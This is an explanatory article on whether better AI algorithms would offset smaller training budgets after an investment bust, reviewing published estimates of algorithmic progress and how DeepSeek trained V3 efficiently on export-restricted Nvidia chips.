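# Would better algorithms make up for smaller AI training budgets after an investment bust?

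## What is the claim that better algorithms would soften an AI bust?

The claim is that researchers would keep improving algorithms during an AI bust, so progress in AI would slow by less than spending did. An AI bust is a sharp, lasting fall in investment in AI, whatever share prices do, and it would leave developers with less money for chips. Developers train a model by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it predicts its data well. They have made models stronger by using more chips, which takes money, and by finding algorithms that get more out of each chip, which takes researchers.

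The claim has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, methods only need to keep improving at roughly their old pace. In the ambitious version, scarcity makes them improve faster, because people who cannot buy more chips have to think harder about how to use the ones they have. A columnist for The Indian Express took the ambitious view in November 2026, in a list of possible benefits of a bust. The columnist wrote that adversity favours making do with fewer Nvidia chips and less Nvidia funding, and that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had already built capable models at a fraction of the cost.

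The same column also makes a historical argument. The columnist credits AI research's two "winters", in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, with moving researchers towards machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following explicit rules. Today's boom grew out of that work. But this brief account describes a change in research direction and leaves open whether a lack of money caused it. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey discusses the link between scarcity and efficiency in a separate essay.

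### What the computing is for

Researchers measure computing in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Before a developer commits to a big training run, its researchers test new methods in many smaller runs, and the computing used for these is called experiment compute. Inference compute is the computing the finished model uses to answer users.

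All of this work draws on the same pool of chips, so a saving in one place can free chips for another. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Meta's remarks to investors that Muse, its AI product, is "very compute-intensive to run". Meta expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. That saving on inference might free chips for research, but it would not make the next model cheaper to train.

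Algorithmic progress here means any improvement in methods, code or training data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. It is usually measured by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 10 units of compute to bring a model to a certain exam score and a new method takes 5, the gain is 2. A second improvement that also gives a gain of 2 on its own would bring the total to 4, as long as the two don't remove the same waste.

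### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one short formula:

E = A × C

C is training compute. A is the algorithmic multiplier, the combined efficiency gain since a chosen starting date, when A equals 1. E is effective compute, the amount of computing a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods available on the starting date. If a developer with 10,000 chips finds a method that halves the compute needed, A goes from 1 to 2 and E doubles. Keeping the old method and buying another 10,000 chips would double C and have the same effect on E.

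The claim is appealing because, under the formula, E keeps growing as long as A does, even if a bust holds C level. But the formula assumes that A and C can change independently, which is the main point in dispute. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which take chips, so a chip shortage could hold back both A and C.

The way A is measured raises a further problem. A compute-equivalent gain compares two ways of reaching the same capability, often one that some model already has. Suppose a developer trains the world's best model in January with 100 units of compute, and in December a rival matches it with 10. Reaching that capability now takes a tenth of the compute, which is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the rise in what the most capable models can do, and there has been none here, because December's best model is no better than January's. The frontier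 would move if somebody used the rival's method with the full 100 units and it worked as well at that scale as it did at 10. The rival may also have trained its model on the outputs of the stronger one, a practice known as distillation, which isn't an option for a developer at the frontier.

As the columnist presents it, the DeepSeek example is about the cost of building "capable" models, so it bears mainly on catch-up. If catch-up continued during a bust while the frontier stalled, the public would get increasingly cheap versions of what AI can already do. The columnist expects this and counts wider adoption among the benefits, so in that sense the bust would be softened. Someone who wants to know when AI will first be able to do a new thing would see the same years as a standstill.

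### The opposing claim

A reader made the case against this claim in a reply to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who had written a post on what a crash in AI stocks might mean. The reader thought a burst bubble might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the technology of its day. The reader argued that AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, both of which depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A bust would break the growth in investment and probably the growth in people too. Progress in algorithms would then slow along with compute, so it could do little to soften the bust.

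The reader contrasted AI with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a lack of money was hardly what limited progress in phones. One rich company is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on the comparison. It depends on the link from investment and people to algorithmic progress, which the reader asserted without measuring. The modest form of the claim holds if a team of constant size with a constant number of chips can keep finding gains at the old rate, but not if the easy improvements go first and the team has to keep growing to maintain that rate.

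Todd agreed with much of this. If investment in compute fell a lot and stayed down, he wrote, progress in AI capabilities would slow a lot during that time. But he added that stocks could crash without investment falling much, since the companies that run the largest data centres earn most of their money from businesses that do not rise and fall with the economy. He also wrote that past spending had already secured a lot of growth in compute, so the effects of a cut might take a couple of years to arrive, and by then new advances might have brought investors back.

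The reader accepted the point about timing and now thought it less likely that lower investment and weaker capabilities would reinforce each other in a downward loop. But the reader still thought algorithmic progress depends on investment.

Todd had doubts about his first qualification. He noted that when he wrote the post, the big companies' spending was much lower relative to their revenues, and less of the investment in compute seemed to be financed by debt. The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 support his doubts. Fitzgerald puts the free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the cash left over after capital spending) at about $62 billion for the preceding twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. For the quarter alone, Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Companies in that position have less cash to fall back on if lenders pull back.

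The point about timing looks stronger. According to figures Fitzgerald quotes, Google ended the quarter with $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Meta will start paying to lease new data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. These commitments cover energy and buildings as well as chips, and a buyer in trouble can try to get out of a contract, but they suggest that a decision to cut spending in one quarter would take a good while to affect how much computing hardware is installed.

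### Three sizes of bust

The delay arises because investment pays for new AI chips, while training uses all the chips a developer already has running. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and each year it buys 50,000 more while 10,000 wear out. After a year it has 140,000. If it halves its purchases, it has 115,000, so its stock still grows by 15% even though its spending on chips has fallen by 50%. The stock stops growing if purchases fall by 80%, to 10,000 a year, and shrinks if they fall further.

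After a bust, the compute available for training can therefore grow more slowly than before, stay level (a freeze), or fall (a cut).

The columnist for The Indian Express expects the installed stock to outlast a bust and compares it with the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the dot-com years, which later made internet access cheap. But chips age much faster than cable. Google puts the useful life of its servers and networking equipment at about six years. Keeping the stock the same size for longer than that would require steady purchases to replace old machines.

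The table compares the rival claims over a single year, using numbers invented for easy arithmetic. In a normal year, training compute triples and the algorithmic multiplier doubles, so effective compute grows sixfold. The third column shows the modest form of the claim, in which the multiplier still doubles. The fourth shows the view of Todd's reader, in which the multiplier grows only 1.4 times.

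| Size of bust | Training compute | Effective compute if methods improve as before | Effective compute if methods improve more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×3 | ×6 | – |
| Slower growth | ×1.5 | ×3 | ×2.1 |
| Freeze | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |
| Cut by half | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×0.7 |

It helps to read these in doublings, because gains in AI capability tend to follow multiplications of compute, not additions. A sixfold rise is about 2.6 doublings and a twofold rise is one. So a freeze leaves a little under 40% of the normal pace even if algorithmic progress loses nothing at all, and about a fifth if it slows as in the last column. With a cut by half, the doubling of the multiplier only just cancels the loss. (A figure below 1 would not make existing models any worse. Developers would still have them, and would lack the means to train a better one.)

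On these numbers, the modest form of the claim is true but rather limited, because better algorithms would soften the blow without making up for it. To make up for a freeze completely, the multiplier would have to grow sixfold a year instead of twofold, which would require scarcity to speed up research enormously. The result depends on how fast algorithms were improving to begin with. If the multiplier tripled and compute doubled in a normal year, a freeze would leave about 60% of the normal pace.

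### AI investment in December 2026

AI investment was still rising in the latest figures available at the start of December 2026, so a bust, in the sense of falling investment, had not visibly begun. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier by Fitzgerald's count. They expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and early signals pointed to more in 2027. Nvidia, whose sales are the nearest thing to a public measure of the flow of new chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110% on the year. But the leading index of chip makers' shares had fallen 45%, according to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), a market column of 1 December, though the S&P 500 index of large American companies had not fallen the 20% that marks a bear market. Lenders were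 uneasy as well. Notes that the computing provider CoreWeave had issued in April traded near 72 cents on the dollar in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*, where a fund manager said investors expected that the largest companies' spending may peak in 2027 and decline in 2028. Some projects had already stopped, and Christine McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the planned investment halted in the third quarter at an estimated $64 billion. The spending figures end in September and Nvidia's in October, so neither would show cuts made in November, when much of the market turmoil took place.

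## How fast does the computing needed for a given AI capability fall?

The compute needed to reach a given AI capability probably falls by a factor of three to ten each year, though published estimates range from under 2 to about 60. This yearly fall is the growth of the algorithmic multiplier, A, so it roughly limits how much developers could gain from better methods in a bust. The estimates differ partly because researchers studied different tasks in different years, and partly because they measured the fall in two different ways, each with its own weaknesses.

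### Repeating an old result

The most direct approach is to measure how much computing newer models need to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet, a 2012 photo-labelling program that set off the current interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They then trained a series of newer models, mostly from public code with the suggested settings, and counted the FLOP each one used to match AlexNet's accuracy.

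EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed the least compute to match AlexNet, 44 times less than AlexNet itself. It needed about 4 passes through the training images where AlexNet had needed 90, and each pass took half the compute. On average, the compute needed halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

This measurement is clean because the researchers trained the models themselves and changed little from one to the next, but small choices still affect the result. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its training had ended there, the measured gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a model's numbers change during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by two to four times.

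The compute needed fell faster on other tasks. In translation, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute three years later, which means the compute needed halved every six months. The rates for the games Go and Dota were faster still, but they cover a year or less and mostly reflect one research group's work.

Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they thought this was probably important for sustaining the pace of algorithmic progress they saw. The later estimates also come from years of rising investment, so none of these estimates shows how fast methods improve during a bust.

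### Fitting an equation to many models

Retraining hundreds of large models would cost too much, so researchers often collect published results instead. They fit an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, training data and date. After accounting for size and data, they attribute any remaining improvement over time to better algorithms.

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, used about a hundred image-recognition models to estimate that the computing needed for a given capability halves every nine months, or falls about 2.5-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown's direct tests found a slower fall of 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 16 months, but that is well within Epoch's 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

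Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They judged each model by how well it predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. In simplified form, their equation is:

L = a / (N × gᵗ)^α + b / (D × hᵗ)^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. Fitting the equation gives the constants a, b, α, β, g and h. Each year, the number of parameters needed for a given error falls by a factor of g, and the amount of training text needed falls by a factor of h. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for that error falls by a factor of g × h each year.

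The computing needed for a given AI capability was estimated to halve every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year.

This method's weakness is that it relies heavily on the equation, which assumes that gains compound smoothly from year to year. Extended over 2014–2023, the trend implies that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They also note that better methods and bigger training runs tended to come at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their contributions.

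### Whitfill's objection

The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe because it rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university. These differences would bias the estimate little if they were unrelated to how much compute or data each laboratory used, but laboratories choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in small tests.

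The estimate of algorithmic progress could be biased in either direction. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes the gains from both to data, and the estimate is too low. If laboratories with excellent methods do smaller training runs because they can beat their rivals without huge ones, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with the years and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. With a moderate link between data and methods, the fit returned 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

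Whitfill isn't certain which case holds, but he has one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data but not the method, the exponent β is about 0.37, which means that doubling the data cuts the error by about 23%. The 2024 fit puts β at about 0.04, so doubling the data cuts the error by less than 3%. Because the fit attributes so little of the improvement in models to extra data, it attributes the rest to the only other factor, the passage of time. On this first-pass reasoning, the fit overstates algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine.

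If that correction applied to the whole rate, methods would be improving by only about 12% a year. This seems too low, because direct comparisons such as the 44-fold gain on AlexNet don't depend on the equation and show much faster progress. Whitfill himself warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Still, the objection is a good reason not to rely on the precise figure of three.

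### Putting many tests on one scale

Another problem is that models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

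They then used a simpler equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and q is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. Only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. With that value, the estimated q rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

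Estimating k within one model family avoids much of Whitfill's problem, because every model in the family uses the same methods. But the estimate then uses only twelve models. The first two Llama families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no good reason to drop it, so they give a range of 1 to 50 times a year.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

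In the other main method, which uses no equation, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds the first model to reach it, and then looks for later models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. A line through these models shows how fast the compute needed is falling. Hernandez and Brown used a similar method, but here the researcher relies on estimates of the compute other people used.

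Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks, and drew a line for each step of five points on the index. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line. An average weighted towards the lines he trusted most gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

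This method is weak because a line through a few points can have almost any slope. Scher's lines implied that the training compute needed falls by anywhere from about 2 times to about 30,000 times a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would add up to an implausible fall of about 244 million times in a year.

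One reader argued that the result depended on a few inefficient models. Developers are widely thought to have used extra compute on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 to make up for weaker methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level, the trend line starts too high, and the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted that the two models weren't driving the results, but said an average shouldn't move that much when only two models are removed.

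So wasteful models explain only part of the high figure. More of it probably comes from Scher's choice to measure catch-up progress. A developer that is catching up already knows that the goal is reachable and can use distillation. Scher counted distilled models, while the 2025 benchmark study tried to exclude them. The recent models he counted are also more likely to "reason" at length before answering, so they use more compute to answer questions and can reach the same capability with less training compute. Developers also tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks. The 2024 study avoided most of these effects because it looked only at the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That probably makes its figure too low for catch-up today.

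The Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, provide a rough check. Scher found that a Qwen3 model beat a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. But Qwen3 was the generation for which Alibaba mentioned using distillation. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* leaves Qwen3 out and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 4 a year across the earlier generations. That estimate is highly uncertain because it rests on few comparisons.

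Scher didn't fully accept his own headline figure. Overall, he expected the training compute needed to match an existing capability to fall by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He also forecast that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score would be reachable a year later with a twentieth of its training compute. The reader who had challenged him guessed about a thirteenth for the same target, which suggests that they disagreed more about the method than about the likely answer.

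### A best guess

Anson Ho, who worked on both of the language-model studies, reviewed this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter published by Epoch AI. His best guess was that the computing needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day. But he thought methods with different weaknesses were unlikely to agree on "several times a year" by coincidence.

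He also made a comparison that needs little statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The scores of other GPT models give a rough estimate of how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match it. This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

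| Source | Capability compared | Models | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | AlexNet and successors, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | About 100 models | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | Most capable models, with k from 12 Llama models | 6× | 1–50× |
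| MIRI | Artificial Analysis index | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement from several studies | – | 10× | 2–50× |

Later estimates differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing needed falls 2- to 6-fold a year, while training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a 3- to 60-fold fall a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis based not on training but on what users pay to run openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the analysis found that the price fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Raw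 prices for a fixed capability fell much faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year, but they are poor evidence about algorithms because they also reflect cheaper chips and changes in how companies price their models.

### How much of the gain is better data

There have been fewer clever inventions than a tenfold yearly gain would suggest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Anson Ho found this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

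Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. He thought better data had done far more than most other changes, such as new ways to adjust a model's parameters during training. He could name few truly algorithmic changes in recent years that made a massive difference. The main one was training models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and even that depends on having good problems.

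Spending on data fits his account. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and according to Anson Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Models can also write training data for other models, which can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute used to train that model. Researchers who count only the small model's compute will record a huge efficiency gain, even though the large model had to be trained first.

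Experiments offer some support too. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small training runs that paired model designs, from GPT-2 to the newer OLMo-2, with datasets from different years. The oldest dataset held only about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Newer ones draw on much more of the web and filter it more carefully, in some cases with a program trained to predict which pages will help a model most. Most of the gain came from the data. The paper calls it naive to conclude that work on model design hardly mattered, and small runs could easily miss design changes that help mainly in large ones.

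Better data probably can't explain the whole fall in computing needed. The 2024 study tested how well models predict ordinary text, where carefully chosen training data should help less than on exam-style benchmarks, and still found a nearly threefold efficiency gain per year. The 2025 study tried to exclude distilled models and found a sixfold gain per year. But its equation can't separate better data from better methods, and Anson Ho says he isn't sure the numbers add up.

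The effects of a bust depend a good deal on where the gains come from. If better data accounts for much of the yearly fall in computing needed, a developer could in principle keep improving its data without buying more chips. But it would have to keep paying for the data or generate it on chips it already has. Cutting the data budget would then slow algorithmic progress directly.

### Repeating last year's best model

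Suppose a developer trained the world's best model last year in 90 days, using all of its training chips, and has the same chips this year. If the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year, the developer could do it in 30 days this year and 10 days next year. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the same job would take 9 days this year and less than one day next year.

A bust that cut the number of chips would do little to change this. At the threefold rate, the developer could lose two-thirds of its chips and still match last year's best model in 90 days. At the tenfold rate, it could lose nine-tenths. Even the lower estimate suggests that the computing needed for existing capabilities would keep falling after quite a deep cut, as long as methods kept improving at the old pace.

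But all of these savings are in matching capabilities that already exist. If the new method worked as well at the frontier, a full 90-day run would equal 270 days with the old method at the threefold rate and 900 days at the tenfold rate. We can't tell from the measured rates whether it would, and Anson Ho points out that any part of the saving that comes from distillation wouldn't carry over.

Hernandez and Brown's method could also underestimate progress. They think it misses the biggest gains, which come before a capability first appears. They estimate that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, could easily have taken at least a thousand times more compute. AlphaGo's makers found better methods instead, and a measurement that starts with AlphaGo leaves those out.

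The 2025 benchmark study comes closest to giving a figure for the frontier. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on its capability scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute had stayed level, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the normal pace. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or from about a fifth of that pace to nearly all of it. The estimate assumes that laboratories would have found the same improvements without more compute, and that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) call the second assumption into question.

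## How did DeepSeek train strong models on restricted chips?

DeepSeek trained strong models on restricted chips mainly by designing a model that does far less arithmetic for each word it learns from, and by changing how its chips exchange data. The restrictions were also fairly mild, because the chips used to train its best-known model, DeepSeek-V3, were nearly as good for the job as the ones American developers had. DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. It lets anyone download its models and publishes long reports on how it trained them, so outsiders can study its efficiency gains more closely than those of most developers.

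### The chips DeepSeek could buy

The American government has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The original rules covered chips that were very fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H100, which American developers were about to adopt, met both conditions. Nvidia therefore made the H800, a version for China with slower links between chips.

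*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compares the H800 with the H100. H100s in the same machine exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, and H800s at 400. Nvidia also slowed down the H800's most precise arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, but the H800 is as fast as the H100 at the less precise arithmetic that AI uses.

In October 2023 the US government dropped its condition about the speed of links between chips and based its limits on computing power, which ended legal sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which is weaker at training but still good at running trained models.

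DeepSeek could buy H800s for about a year, and it could keep using the chips it already had. AI policy researchers Heim and Huang noted in the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that it had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. It reportedly had 50,000 H800s as well. It could also rent chips from cloud companies in China and abroad, because the export rules didn't cover renting.

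### Running only part of the network

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts.

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts splits most of each layer into many small networks called experts. A typical layer of V3 has 256 of them, plus one that all tokens share. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token only to the eight with the highest scores. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters each token uses multiplied by the number of tokens, so V3 needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic it would need if every token used all its parameters. V3 can still store what it learns across all 671 billion parameters.

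The main difficulty is that routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. The chips holding those experts fall behind, and the other experts learn little. DeepSeek dealt with this by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the adjustment goes down for experts that received too many tokens and up for those that received too few.

People often compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, while V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, about an eleventh as many, and performed at least as well.

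Most of this gap in chip-hours seems to come from the mixture of experts. Both developers trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters on each token, 11 times as many as V3. The gap in chip-hours is about the same size, so DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as Meta's. DeepSeek's other techniques were still important, because a mixture of experts is hard to run efficiently, and without them the chips could easily have been idle much of the time.

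### Saving memory

A language model reads a text by comparing each token with the ones before it, a process called attention. For every earlier token, it keeps a "key", which it uses to determine relevance, and a "value", the information it takes from the token if the token is relevant. When it writes a long answer, it has to keep all these keys and values in the chip's memory.

V3 does this comparison 128 times in parallel in each layer, and each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers. With the plainest version of attention, it would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 4 megabytes per token across all 61 layers, so 10,000 tokens would take up about 40 gigabytes, half the memory of an H800.

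DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values into a single list of 512 numbers and rebuilds what it needs from it. It stores another 64 numbers for the token's position, for a total of 576 numbers per token per layer instead of 32,768. The same 10,000 tokens therefore take up about 0.7 gigabytes. Other developers had already found versions of attention that use less memory, and the saving over those is smaller. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the reduction at up to 93.3%.

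But multi-head latent attention probably contributed little to the low chip-hours of the V3 run. During the main stage of training, the model processes a whole passage at once and doesn't need to store keys and values for later. The technique helps when the model writes text, either for users or for training by trial and error. The savings free chips for research, which matters a lot to a laboratory that can't easily buy more. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing to run models for users.

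### Using shorter numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use half the memory, take half as long to send between chips, and let an H800 do about twice as many operations per second.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so the chip has to round heavily. If one value of 1,000 shares a scale with thousands of values near 0.1, the small values may round to zero, and the model loses the information they held. DeepSeek reduced this rounding error by dividing the numbers into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that one large value affects only its own block. It also added up the results in 32-bit arithmetic and kept the most sensitive calculations in higher precision. In DeepSeek's tests, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

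DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers makes the comparison with Llama a little less flattering. Its chips should have done more arithmetic per hour than Meta's, but they did about the same. DeepSeek probably lost much of the advantage because a mixture of experts has to move a lot of data around.

### Working around slow links

V3's experts are spread across many chips, so a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back in almost every layer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, eight to a machine. It assumed data could move at about 160 gigabytes a second in each direction between chips in the same machine, but at only 50 between machines. Without careful planning, the chips would have spent much of their time waiting for data from other machines.

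One way DeepSeek reduced the waiting was to limit each token to experts on at most four machines. The token's data crosses the slow link once for each machine, and a chip on the other side passes it to its neighbours over the fast link. Because the fast link carries 3.2 times as much data, each machine can pass a token to 3.2 of its experts on average before the fast link becomes the bottleneck. Four machines can therefore serve about 13 experts per token, more than the eight that V3 uses.

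DeepSeek also dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to managing this traffic, which left the rest free for training.

Finally, DeepSeek changed the order of the work. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to adjust its parameters. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches of data through the chips from both ends at once. A chip can compute on one batch while it sends the results of another, so most of the communication overlaps with computation.

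Heim and Huang think the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's work, despite all this effort. The details of V3 support this view. To satisfy the export rules, Nvidia slowed only the links inside a machine, while much of DeepSeek's engineering dealt with the links between machines, which are also slow in a cluster of H100s. The H100's faster internal links would have eased the constraints. But DeepSeek's largest saving, running about a twentieth of the network, has little to do with links and would have worked on either chip.

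### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.576 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours, 2.664 million, went on pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Another 119,000 went on teaching it to handle longer documents and 5,000 on post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. With 2,048 chips, the run would take about 57 days.

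These figures look plausible because they imply that DeepSeek's chips worked at about the same pace as Meta's, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubted them. Most of the confusion was about what the figure covered.

DeepSeek wrote that its figure leaves out earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, methods and data. Heim and Huang say it also omits staff, data and the cost of setting up the infrastructure. Because the $2 is an assumed rental price, the figure excludes the cost of buying the chips too. It covers only repeating the final run with a known method, whereas a laboratory inventing V3 would also have to pay for failed attempts.

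The 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had give a rough idea of its total cost. Renting that many H800s at $2 an hour each would cost about $876 million a year, almost 160 times the widely quoted $5.6 million for the V3 run. If DeepSeek had only a fifth as many, the rent would still be about $175 million a year. A cluster of 50,000 chips could supply all the chip-hours of the V3 run in 56 hours, so most of its time must have gone to other work, such as experiments, failed runs, or running models for users.

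DeepSeek's experiments were probably essential. Heim and Huang suggest that a laboratory may need many chips at first to learn how to train with few, because it discovers efficient methods by trial and error. If so, the V3 run is poor evidence of what a developer with only 2,048 chips could achieve, since DeepSeek had many thousands and used 2,048 for the final run.

### How exceptional V3 was

Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as much computing to train as V3, but V3 was probably a much smaller improvement on the general trend. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it should have fallen by a factor of about 1.6 in the five months between the two models. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho guessed for Epoch AI, the factor would be 2.6. An elevenfold drop would take about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster.

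But Llama was easy to beat. Scher's critic had called it inefficient, and Meta had chosen not to use the mixture of experts, which was already a well-known design. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek needed about twice the computing to get the same results as the strongest American developers, and twice as much again because it learned less from its data, or four times as much altogether. If he was right, those developers were already far more efficient than Meta, and a model that beat Llama by a factor of 11 might only have caught up with them or edged ahead.

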